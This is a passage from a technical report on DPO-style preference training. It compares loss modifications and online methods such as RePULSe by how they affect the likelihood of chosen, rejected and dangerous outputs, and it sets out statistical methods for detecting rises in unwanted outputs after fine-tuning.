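3. **Decide what to do with the high-scoring pairs.** Where possible, draw more samples and build a pair of mixed type for the same prompt. Otherwise, remove the pair or give it less weight in the loss. Reweighting by CHES is a reasonable compromise when data are scarce, but the experiments here tested only removal. Reserve SFT for pairs whose rejected output would do no harm if it became more likely.
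4. **Train on small samples.** Train one copy of the model on a sample of the original data, one on the filtered data and one on a random selection of the same size as the filtered set. Use the same learning rate and number of updates for all of them. Subsets of 512 pairs were enough to show clear differences in log-probability on UltraFeedback.
5. **Compare behaviour on prompts kept out of training.** Count unwanted outputs from each copy and from the model before training. If the filtered copy does no better than the random one, the filter isn't earning its cost. Record the log-probabilities too, but let the counts decide, since the filtered models refused more often even as their chosen refusals became less likely.

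## Choosing the training loss

Even with well-chosen pairs, the loss only rewards a wider margin between the chosen and rejected outputs, so researchers have also changed the loss itself. Some changes keep the chosen output from losing probability. Others penalize the rejected output or limit how far the whole model can move from the reference model. Most are of the first kind, which does little to stop a dangerous answer from becoming more likely.

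### The range of weights that works

DPO pushes the chosen output up and the rejected output down with equal weight. Yuan and colleagues extended their entanglement formulas to losses with unequal weights, $d_w$ on the chosen output and $d_l$ on the rejected one:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\left(d_w\|g_w\|^2 - d_l\langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \approx \eta\left(d_w\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - d_l\|g_l\|^2\right)$$

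When the inner product is positive, the outputs move in the intended directions only if the ratio of the weights lies in a certain range:

$$\frac{\langle g_w, g_l\rangle}{\|g_w\|^2} \;<\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;<\; \frac{\|g_l\|^2}{\langle g_w, g_l\rangle}$$

For a pair with squared gradient norms of 4 (chosen) and 9 (rejected) and an inner product of 5, the range is 1.25 to 1.8. DPO's ratio is 1, so both outputs become less likely. If the norms are swapped, the range is 0.56 to 0.8, and DPO makes both outputs more likely. The two ranges don't overlap, so no single ratio suits both pairs. A loss that favours the chosen output throughout a dataset will help the first pair and make the second one worse.

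*DPO-Shift* reports these gradient products for UltraFeedback's test pairs, using Llama 3-8B after SFT. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs and smaller than the rejected output's squared gradient norm for 81.7%. For the other 18% or so, a small DPO step on the pair alone would make its rejected output more likely. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, and the figure covers only the start of training, but it suggests that joint rises are far from rare even in ordinary data.

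### Adding an SFT term

The simplest remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen output to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term. The term adds almost no computation, because DPO already computes the same log-probability. Let $w$ be the weight of the SFT push relative to the DPO push, so that $d_w/d_l = 1 + w$. For the first pair above, the chosen output changes by $-1 + 4w$ and the rejected one by $-4 + 5w$.

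| SFT weight $w$ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 0.5 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| 1 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| 4 | +15 | +16 | −1 |

Training makes the chosen output more likely and the rejected output less likely, as intended, only when $w$ is between 0.25 and 0.8. Above 0.8, both become more likely. Above 3, the rejected output gains more than the chosen one, so the margin shrinks. This happens because, in this pair, training on the chosen output raises the likelihood of the rejected output more than that of the chosen one.

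Keeping $w$ in such a narrow range is hard. The weight equals $\alpha/(\beta c)$, where $c$ is DPO's own weight, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. With the common settings $\beta$ = 0.1 and $\alpha$ = 1, $w$ starts at 20 and rises. *Rethinking DPO* likewise notes that, with these settings, the SFT term outweighs DPO's push on the chosen output at least tenfold. If the code averages the SFT term over the tokens of a 200-token output, $w$ starts at 0.1, enters the range when $c$ falls to 0.2, and leaves it when $c$ falls to about 0.06. Developers who copy a value of $\alpha$ from someone else's code should therefore check whether that code averages the SFT term over tokens.

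*Rethinking DPO* tested the SFT term on Qwen 0.5B, using 1% of UltraFeedback and 100 passes through the data. Plain DPO made both the chosen and rejected outputs less likely. With $\alpha$ = 1, the chosen outputs' probability rose towards 100% and the rejected outputs' fell towards zero, so the gap between them widened despite the heavy SFT weight. This may be because many of these pairs had smaller inner products than the example. The model also moved much further from the reference than it did with the other remedies, and so many passes over a small dataset make memorisation more likely.

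The evidence for the SFT term is better in safety training, where it prevented the drop in refusals that Razin and colleagues found under plain DPO. Most of their training pairs consisted of two refusals, so making the rejected output more likely did little harm. Giving the SFT term a large weight would be riskier in a dataset that pairs refusals with dangerous answers.

### Penalising a fall in the chosen output

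DPOP, the loss that Pal and colleagues proposed, adds a penalty for such a fall to DPO's loss on a pair:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \lambda\max(0, -\Delta(y_w))\big]\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. DPOP needs no extra passes through the model. Its penalty is zero whenever the chosen output has gained probability, so it does nothing against outcome A, in which both outputs gained.

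While the penalty applies, the ratio of the weights is $1 + \lambda$, which can be too high. With $\lambda = 1$, the first pair has a ratio of 2, and a step raises the chosen output by 3 and the rejected one by 1. Once the chosen output is back above its reference level, ordinary DPO resumes and lowers the chosen output by 1 and the rejected one by 4. If the gradients stayed the same, the penalty would apply on about one step in four. The chosen output would stay near its starting level while the rejected one fell by an average of 2.75 per step.

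A toy experiment in *Rethinking DPO* shows a similar pattern. It trained a small network on four prompts, each with four possible answers, only two of which appeared in the training pair. DPOP kept the chosen answers from losing probability, but for one prompt the chosen answer ended with almost the same probability it started with. Some of the rejected answer's probability went to answers outside the data, as it did under DPO. DPO with an SFT term suppressed those answers better.

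### Bounding the effect of the rejected output

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so DPO can keep reducing its loss by making the rejected output ever less likely, whatever happens to the chosen one. *Rethinking DPO* removes this option with Bounded-DPO (BDPO). Where DPO uses the trained model's probability for the rejected output, BDPO uses a mixture with the reference model:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \pi_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\pi_\theta + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

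Here $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers recommend 0.5. The mixture cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$, however unlikely the rejected output becomes. The loss can therefore stay at or below its starting value only if the chosen output keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the chosen output can lose at most half its probability, or 0.69 units of log-probability, whereas it lost 10 units in outcome B. The proof assumes a single pair and a loss that falls at every step, so the guarantee does not extend to a real run with many pairs.

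BDPO sets no upper limit on the probability of the rejected output. At the start of training, the mixture halves the push against that output, so the preferred output has twice the weight of the rejected one. In the first pair, both outputs initially become more likely, but the push strengthens as the rejected output's probability grows, and if the gradients stayed fixed, its rise would stop at 25%. In the pair with the norms reversed, even the full push is too weak, and the rejected output keeps becoming more likely.

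The researchers compared the losses on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The table gives IFEval total scores and GSM8K accuracy in per cent.

| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
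| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

BDPO has the best score in every column, but the researchers ran each configuration only once. IFEval has 541 test items, so an accuracy near 20% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and most gaps between the remedies are smaller than that.

### Running SFT inside preference training

Jian and colleagues keep an SFT objective active throughout preference training. Their method, Stable Preference Optimization, divides the parameters in two. The original weights of the model learn from SFT as well as from the preference loss, while LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights) specialise in preferences. The objective is

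$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \mathcal{L}^*_{\text{SFT}}\big) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}^*_{\text{SFT}}$ is the lowest SFT loss that the original weights could reach with the current adapters. The last term is the gradient-norm penalty, which, as explained earlier, applies in the opposite case from the one their analysis calls for.

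Finding $\mathcal{L}^*_{\text{SFT}}$ exactly would require a full SFT run for every update. The algorithm instead copies the original parameters, takes $K$ steps of SFT on the copy, and uses the result as an estimate. Each preference update requires $K$ additional training steps and memory for a second set of parameters. The penalty also adds computation because its gradient involves second derivatives. For the original parameters, the second term acts as an ordinary SFT term with weight $\lambda$, so it has the same problem with the range of weights.

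On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 44.3% accuracy after SFT, 35.4% after SFT followed by DPO, and 49.3% with the new method. LLaMA-3.2-1B reached 50.5%, 49.6% and 54.4%, respectively. These gains are much larger than those in the BDPO comparison, although both models are small.

The researchers also tracked an output outside the training pairs. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and trained it to prefer five correct answers to five wrong ones, leaving out the model's single most likely output. DPO made the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, but it also made the omitted output more likely. If that output is wrong, training has made the model's most likely error even more likely, and measures based on the pairs won't detect the change. The new method gave more stable results on this example, but a single arithmetic problem is very little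 evidence.

### Changing the balance between the pushes

DPO-Shift weakens the push against the rejected output by multiplying it by a number $f$, usually a little below 1:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta(y_w) - f\,\Delta(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

The ratio of the weights is $1/f$, and the change adds no computation. In the first example pair, the two outputs move in opposite directions only when $f$ is between 0.56 and 0.8. With $f$ = 0.95, both still fall, by 0.75 and 3.55 units, slightly less than under DPO.

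*DPO-Shift* proves that the extra gain in the chosen output's log-probability over a DPO step is proportional to $1 - f$ and to the average inner product of the gradients. The margin is smaller than with DPO, also in proportion to $1 - f$. In experiments with Llama 3-8B, lower values of $f$ left both chosen and rejected outputs more likely, and the model separated fewer pairs correctly. At $f$ = 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text. Values above 1 strengthen the push against the rejected output, which might appeal to a developer worried about unsafe answers.

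On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scored answers out of 10, Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 with DPO, and 6.44, 6.74 and 6.12 with DPO-Shift at $f$ = 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The low score at 0.95, between two higher ones, suggests that much of the variation is noise. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model, changed far more. On the chosen answers in the test set, it was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 with $f$ = 0.95. Lower perplexity on these answers matters for imitating a stronger model, but it doesn't show how likely unwanted answers are. The paper also reports a win rate against DPO, but the judge saw the chosen answer and rewarded closeness to it, which favoured the property that DPO-Shift was designed to improve.

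A fixed $f$ can't suit every pair, and normalised preference optimization, which Yuan and colleagues propose, sets the ratio separately for each one. It divides each gradient by its own norm, so the update follows

$$\frac{g_w}{\|g_w\|} - \frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}$$

The ratio of the weights becomes $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$. For the first pair that is 1.5, inside the range of 1.25 to 1.8, and the chosen output gains 0.33 units while the rejected one loses 0.5. With the norms swapped, the ratio is 0.67, which is also inside that pair's range. The ratio always falls within the range unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. Among the losses discussed here, this is the only one that guarantees that the chosen output becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, though only for a small step of plain gradient descent on a single pair. Spillover from the rest of the batch can still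 make a rejected output more likely.

This method also takes more computation than ordinary training. It needs a separate gradient norm for every output, while ordinary training adds up the gradients of a whole batch in one backward pass. SimPO, an existing loss, can approximate the method with less computation because it divides each log-probability by the output's length, and longer outputs tend to have larger gradients. This helps when the two outputs differ greatly in length, but not when they are equally long and nearly identical. On TL;DR, the average log-probabilities per token of chosen and rejected summaries both fell under SimPO.

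The same researchers also propose sparse preference optimization, which is meant to leave out the shared words that align the gradients. The loss gives each token a learned score, counts only tokens whose score exceeds a threshold, and adds a small penalty for each token counted. In a pair of sentiment labels, it would ideally compare "positive" with "negative" and ignore the rest of the sentence. The scores must be trained along with the model, and the loss does not constrain the probabilities of the ignored tokens. That could be a problem if a dangerous answer shares most of its instructions with a harmless one. Yuan and colleagues present both methods as potential designs rather than tested ones.

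### Replacing the penalty on distance from the reference

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* replaces the KL divergence in the objective from which DPO was derived with another measure of distance. Each such measure is defined by a function $f(t)$, where $t$ is the trained model's probability for an output divided by the reference model's. (This $f$ is unrelated to the multiplier in DPO-Shift.) For the KL divergence, $f(t) = t\log t$.

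The researchers prove that the resulting loss would be the same if the penalty covered only outputs that appear in the dataset. Under that weaker penalty, the best solution can lower $t$ for both outputs of a pair to the value where $f$ is smallest. For $t\log t$ that value is 0.37, so both outputs would then lose at least 63% of their probability. The researchers therefore look for functions whose minimum is at $t$ = 1 or above. They prove that this condition is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

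Their choice, $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, gives a loss called SquaredPO:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta(y_w)e^{-\Delta(y_w)} - \Delta(y_l)e^{-\Delta(y_l)}\big]\Big)$$

This loss takes about as much compute as DPO and adds no new setting to tune. The factor $e^{-\Delta}$ greatly magnifies any fall in probability. With $\beta$ = 0.1, once the rejected output has fallen by 4 units and the chosen output by 1, the loss is practically zero and the pair stops influencing training, whereas DPO would keep widening the margin between them.

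The expression $\Delta e^{-\Delta}$ peaks at $\Delta$ = 1 and declines after that, so the loss reverses direction for outputs that have gained enough probability. Once a chosen output is more than 2.7 times as likely as before, the loss starts to lower its probability, which limits how far chosen and rejected outputs can rise together. But if a rejected output has risen that far, perhaps through spillover from other pairs, the loss raises its probability further. This effect is weak, but it matters to a developer who needs dangerous answers to become less likely.

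The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four passes and asked GPT-4 to compare its summaries with those of the untrained model. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Passes | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 34.7 |

DPO's summaries became much worse with further training, while SquaredPO's did not. Chosen outputs lost probability under both losses, but much less under SquaredPO. Of the chosen outputs that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing probability in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. However, SquaredPO's win rate of 51% means it barely improved on the untrained model, so part of its stability may come from changing the model very little. The settings were standard for DPO, so tuning them for SquaredPO might improve its results.

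The next table gives the value of each loss, with $\beta$ = 0.1, for two outcomes. Both outputs became more likely in outcome A and less likely in outcome B. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Loss | Start | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.554 | 0.554 |
| DPO with an SFT term, $\alpha$ = 0.01 | 1.193 | 0.954 | 1.154 |
| DPOP, $\lambda$ = 1 | 0.693 | 0.554 | 1.103 |
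| BDPO, $\lambda$ = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.526 | 1.263 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ = 0.95 | 0.693 | 0.540 | 0.583 |
| SquaredPO | 0.693 | 0.693 | about 0 |

Of the five modified losses, all but SquaredPO are lower for A than for B. Those four are a good choice for mathematics or for imitating a stronger model, but a poor one when the rejected output is dangerous.

### Online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the current model. If probability moves to a common kind of bad answer, that answer soon appears among the samples and receives a low score. DPO on a fixed dataset has no such correction because it doesn't sample from the model during training.

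Entanglement can still affect these updates. In REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a widely used method, the weight on each output is its reward minus the average reward of the other outputs for the same prompt. Suppose the model gives one correct answer with reward 1 and one wrong answer with reward 0. Their weights are +1 and −1, so the update follows $g_w - g_l$, as in DPO. If the answers share most of their wording, the correct one can lose probability. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), another common method, also compares each answer with the rest of its group. In this case, its update has the same direction as RLOO's, apart from details such as averaging over tokens.

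Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that GRPO sometimes raised the probability of correct answers to mathematics problems only slightly, or lowered it. They called this lazy likelihood displacement and attributed it to penalising every token of a wrong answer equally, including tokens that also belong in correct answers. Their remedy weakens the penalty on those tokens.

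Online training has two advantages over DPO here. If two refusals receive the same reward, both get zero weight and the model learns nothing from comparing them, whereas DPO has to make one of them less likely. A small step along the exact gradient also cannot lower the average reward on the training prompts. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, that average is the total probability of answering correctly, so correct answers as a group should not become less likely, although individual ones may. Real updates use a limited number of samples, so this guarantee is only approximate.

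Neither advantage helps much with rare unwanted outputs, which can be the ones a safety team cares about most. Suppose the probability of a dangerous kind of answer rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, and its reward is 11 points lower than that of a normal answer. The average reward falls by only 0.0001, which a slight improvement in other answers easily outweighs. The KL penalty, which covers the whole distribution, hardly changes either, because the dangerous answer contributes its probability times the rise in its log-probability, or about 0.00002.

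The samples are also likely to miss them. A run with 64,000 samples would include 0.64 such answers on average, and none about half the time.

### Searching for unwanted outputs

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this gap with a method called RePULSe. It looks for outputs that a reward model scores badly and lowers their probability directly, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on normal samples. The combined loss is

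$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tau}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \tau(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,e^{-\kappa r(x,y)}$$

The distribution $\tau$ puts more weight on outputs that have a low reward but are still reasonably likely under the current model. For example, if $\kappa$ is 2 and the dangerous answers score 5 points lower than the others, their weight relative to the others grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the model gives dangerous answers once in 100,000 outputs, they make up about 18% of $\tau$.

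Sampling from $\tau$ exactly is impractical, so the method trains a second language model to imitate it:

1. The second model generates several candidate outputs for a prompt.
2. The method weights each candidate by how likely it is under $\tau$ relative to the second model.
3. It uses these weights when it lowers the candidates' probability in the main model.
4. The second model also trains, so that it keeps up as the main model changes.

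Each RePULSe step needs two sets of samples and takes roughly twice as long as a step of ordinary reinforcement learning. To keep the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates.

Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe on DistilGPT2, a small language model, with the prompt "This man is a" and outputs of at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and any output containing a word from a list of mostly swear words counted as bad. Because the outputs were so short, the researchers could calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly. That probability dropped quickly at first under RLOO and another standard method, PPO, and then hardly changed. Under RePULSe it kept falling and ended much lower, with almost the same average reward. They also report that, overall in their experiments, RePULSe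 gave a better trade-off between average reward and bad outputs, and greater resistance to adversarial prompts.

The method can't search for a kind of bad output that the reward model fails to recognise as bad. The extra term also pushes down the probability of unlikely outputs with no matching push up, which is the situation that causes squeezing. The reinforcement learning term should counteract any resulting harm that shows up in the reward. The second model becomes good at producing the outputs that the developer wants to prevent, so the developer has to keep it secure.

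### What the tests measured

Most of these experiments do not show whether a loss reduces unwanted outputs. A model's win rate can rise because it writes better answers to ordinary requests, even if it also complies with dangerous ones more often. In mathematics, accuracy measures unwanted outputs directly, because every wrong answer is unwanted.

| Method | Main measures of behaviour | Unwanted outputs counted |
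|---|---|---|
| DPO with an SFT term | Refusal rate, IFEval, GSM8K | Dangerous answers, wrong solutions |
| DPOP | IFEval, GSM8K | Wrong solutions |
| BDPO | IFEval, GSM8K | Wrong solutions |
| Stable Preference Optimization | GSM8K, win rates | Wrong solutions |
| DPO-Shift | MT-Bench, win rates | None |
| SquaredPO | Win rates, AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench | None |
| Normalised and sparse preference optimization | None | None |
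| RePULSe | Average reward, total probability of bad outputs | Toxic outputs |

For a model that has to refuse unsafe requests, the SFT term and RePULSe have the most relevant evidence. The SFT term takes much less compute, so it makes sense to try it first, at several weights, and to check separately whether dangerous rejected answers have become more likely. If the unwanted outputs are too rare to appear in ordinary samples, RePULSe may be worth the extra compute. For mathematics, BDPO is a low-compute alternative to DPO, but a developer should repeat the comparison with several random seeds before relying on a gain of one or two points.

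## Measuring whether unwanted outputs have become more likely

A developer can check whether unwanted outputs have become more likely in three ways, each taking more work than the last. The first is to plot the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs during training, which shows whether each is rising or falling. The second is to compute the log-probabilities of a fixed set of other unwanted outputs, which can reveal changes outside the preference pairs. The third is to sample from the model before and after training and label the samples. This estimates how often users will see unwanted outputs, so developers should base release decisions mainly on it.

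### Plotting chosen and rejected outputs separately

The margin can widen in three ways, and a plot of the margin alone does not show which one occurred. Before training, the developer sets aside a few hundred pairs. About every 50 steps, the developer scores these pairs with the model, which requires no text generation, and plots two curves showing the average change in score from the reference model, one for chosen outputs and one for rejected outputs.

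| Chosen | Rejected | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Training has the intended effect on these texts | Continue, and sample later |
| Rises | Rises | Harmless if rejected outputs are only weaker answers, dangerous if they are unsafe | Score similar unsafe outputs now |
| Falls | Falls | Probability is moving to outputs outside the pairs | Read fresh samples to see what the model now writes |
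| Falls | Rises | The preference does not carry over to new pairs, or other pairs are interfering | Check the labels and the mix of data |

The average change in log-probability can hide rejected outputs that have become more likely. If 80% of rejected outputs lose 5 units and 20% gain 5, the average falls by 3. It therefore helps to plot the share of rejected outputs that have gained probability, with separate curves for unsafe requests. *DPO-Shift* compares whole distributions on test pairs, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* follows each chosen output from checkpoint to checkpoint. Averaging per token can also make a large change look small. A fall from −0.5 to −0.6 per token is a total loss of 20 units over 200 tokens.

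### Pairs that stay wrongly ranked

Developers often track reward accuracy, the share of pairs whose margin is higher than in the reference model. A high value does not mean that the chosen outputs are now more likely than the rejected ones. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen output a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50, and training moves these to −58 and −51. Reward accuracy counts this pair as a success, although the rejected output is still about 1,100 times as likely as the chosen one.

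*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) instead measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen output at least as much probability as the rejected one. The paper tested four open models after preference training, including Zephyr-7B-DPO and Llama-2-7B-Chat, on AlpacaFarm's validation pairs. The models ranked only 40% to 42% of the pairs correctly, so the rejected output was more likely in about 60%. Length explains part of this, since chosen outputs are usually longer and every extra token lowers an output's probability. With log-probabilities averaged over tokens, accuracy was 53% to 54%, still close to chance.

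They also tracked DPO training on a public dataset of helpful and harmless answers, using three models of up to 7 billion parameters. In the run they describe most fully, with Pythia-2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs when validation loss was lowest. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

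The reason follows from the DPO loss. If the reference model favours the rejected output by $c$ units of log-probability, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on it is at or below

$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

With $\beta$ = 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.598 to reverse a gap of $c$ = 2, to 0.313 for $c$ = 10, and to 0.007 for $c$ = 50. Even perfect training would leave some pairs in the wrong order. If 60% of raters prefer the chosen output, the ideal model raises the margin by $\log(0.6/0.4)/\beta$, or about 4 units, which is too little to reverse a gap of 10. This limit explains only part of the shortfall in ranking accuracy, because Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would typically have given the four models a raw ranking accuracy of 93% to 99%.

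A wrongly ranked pair is not evidence that training made the rejected output more likely, because that output may have lost 20 units and still be ahead of the preferred one. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. This report uses it to warn that a low loss or a high reward accuracy does not prove that the model now ranks outputs as the raters did.

### Why a higher chosen probability can mean worse outputs

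In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found that picking the checkpoint with the most likely chosen outputs is a poor rule. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss at six settings each. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

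Results were best when the chosen outputs had middling log-probabilities, not when the log-probabilities were highest or the margins widest. A curve with a single bend fitted the relationship between log-probability and results with about a quarter less error than a straight line. Adding an SFT term changed the results mainly when it changed the chosen outputs' log-probabilities, and it could raise them too far.

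Shi and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off. Models that assigned more probability to the chosen outputs recalled facts better on two question-answering tests, while models that assigned them somewhat less probability wrote more varied text. This variety seemed to help on new prompts until it became excessive. The explanation is plausible, but the settings that lowered the probability of the chosen outputs changed other things about the model too, so we can't tell from the experiment whether variety was the cause.

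They propose two warning signs, both based on the ten most likely tokens at each position:

- **Entropy that rises and then falls.** Entropy is highest when the ten tokens are equally likely and zero when one has all the probability. Under DPO and IPO it rose early in training, as alternatives caught up with the chosen tokens. The later fall suggests that some alternatives had overtaken them and begun to dominate, and it often coincided with the peak in answer quality.
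- **A falling total probability for the ten tokens.** Under the hinge loss, entropy kept rising while probability leaked to less likely tokens, so the outputs became more random. Shi and colleagues warn that such a model may start mixing languages.

Both signs are easy to track, and the first fits the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland described. But the study used one family of models and a private reward model, and it did not count unsafe outputs. A model could pass both tests while becoming more likely to answer dangerous requests.

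Other work supports the broader finding. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO, IPO and SLiC all over-optimised in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, meaning that further drift from the reference model stopped helping or did harm. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) argues that training on a fixed dataset raises the probability of responses that the reference model would rarely produce, and that this effect grows as the model drifts. Raters never labelled those responses, so curves for the training pairs cannot show whether the responses are good. In 2025, *Rethinking DPO* still listed the difficulty of correcting rankings among DPO's limitations. A limited search found no repeat of either 2024 study on a model released in 2025 or 2026.

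### Scoring unwanted outputs from outside the data

A probe set is a fixed list of prompts with unwanted outputs that do not appear in the training pairs. For a model that must refuse unsafe requests, the set could contain dangerous answers written by other models, answers that earlier versions gave in testing, and paraphrases of both. The developer computes the probability of each unwanted output under the reference model and again at each checkpoint.

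The probe set also needs acceptable outputs for the same prompts. Ren and Sutherland found that every kind of output they tracked lost probability under DPO, including random sentences. If the unsafe probes fall by 10 units and refusals of the same requests fall by 25, the unsafe answers have become more likely relative to those refusals, even though a plot of the unsafe probes alone would look reassuring.

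The log-probability of one wording is a poor measure of how likely a whole class of outputs is. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts, and the developer has 200 compliant answers to that request, each with a log-probability near −50. Their combined probability is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, a negligible part of the 0.001 probability that the model complies, so all 200 could become less likely even if the compliance rate tripled.

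Scoring a short opening covers more unwanted answers than scoring a complete answer, because the probability of the opening equals the total probability of every answer that begins with it. A developer can therefore track the probability that a reply to a dangerous request opens with "Here are the steps". This still misses unwanted answers that open differently, and it counts replies that start helpfully and then refuse.

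Calculating the exact probability of the whole class of unwanted outputs is rarely possible. Zhao and colleagues had to evaluate about 50,000 possible first tokens in their swear-word experiment, even though the outputs were only two tokens long. Adding a third token would multiply the work by about 50,000.

### Sampling before and after training

The most direct check is to run the same prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, shuffle the outputs, and have one judge assess them without knowing which model produced which. The prompts should be absent from training and resemble what users send, and new kinds of prompt need separate tests.

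Sampling settings affect the measured rate of unwanted outputs. Suppose an unsafe answer begins with a token that has a probability of 1%, and a refusal begins with a token that has the other 99%. At a temperature of 0.5, a common setting that favours likely tokens, the 1% falls to about 0.01%. Shi and colleagues also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 75% of the probability, which would exclude the unsafe token in this example. A developer should test with the finished product's settings, and also at a temperature of 1 if customers can change them.

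If $n$ independent samples contain no unwanted output, the largest rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Finding no unwanted outputs in 3,000 samples puts an upper bound of about 0.1% on their rate, but doesn't show that training left the rate unchanged. The rate could have risen tenfold, from 0.001% to 0.01%, and the models before and after training would each still be likely to produce none in 3,000 samples.

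Detecting a change takes more samples. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size, the number needed from each model is about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates before and after training.

| Rate before | Rate after | Samples needed from each model |
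|---|---|---|
| 25.6% | 66.6% | 20 |
| 1% | 3% | 770 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 7,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 78,500 |

The top row shows the rise in compliance that Razin and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A developer could have detected it in minutes. The rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is much harder to detect. With 3,000 samples from each model instead of 7,800, the chance of detecting it is about 41%.

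These figures assume one sample per prompt. Samples for the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information about other prompts. Zhao and colleagues drew five samples for each of 10,000 prompts from their smaller model. With $m$ samples per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required number of samples is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For five samples per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 2.2, so 7,800 samples become about 17,000.

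Zhao and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data, because the usual formula fails for rates near zero. Bootstrapping also fails when the data contain no unwanted outputs, since every resample also contains none. In that case, the 3/$n$ rule gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the rate.

### Errors of the judge

A judge that makes few mistakes can still swamp a rare event. Let $s$ be the share of unwanted outputs that the judge catches and $f$ the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. The share of all outputs that it flags is then

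$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

Suppose the judge catches 90% of unwanted outputs and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable ones. If the true rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, the flagged share rises only from 1.09% to 1.27%. Detecting that difference takes about 58,000 samples from each model. At a true rate of 0.1%, 11 of every 12 flags are false alarms.

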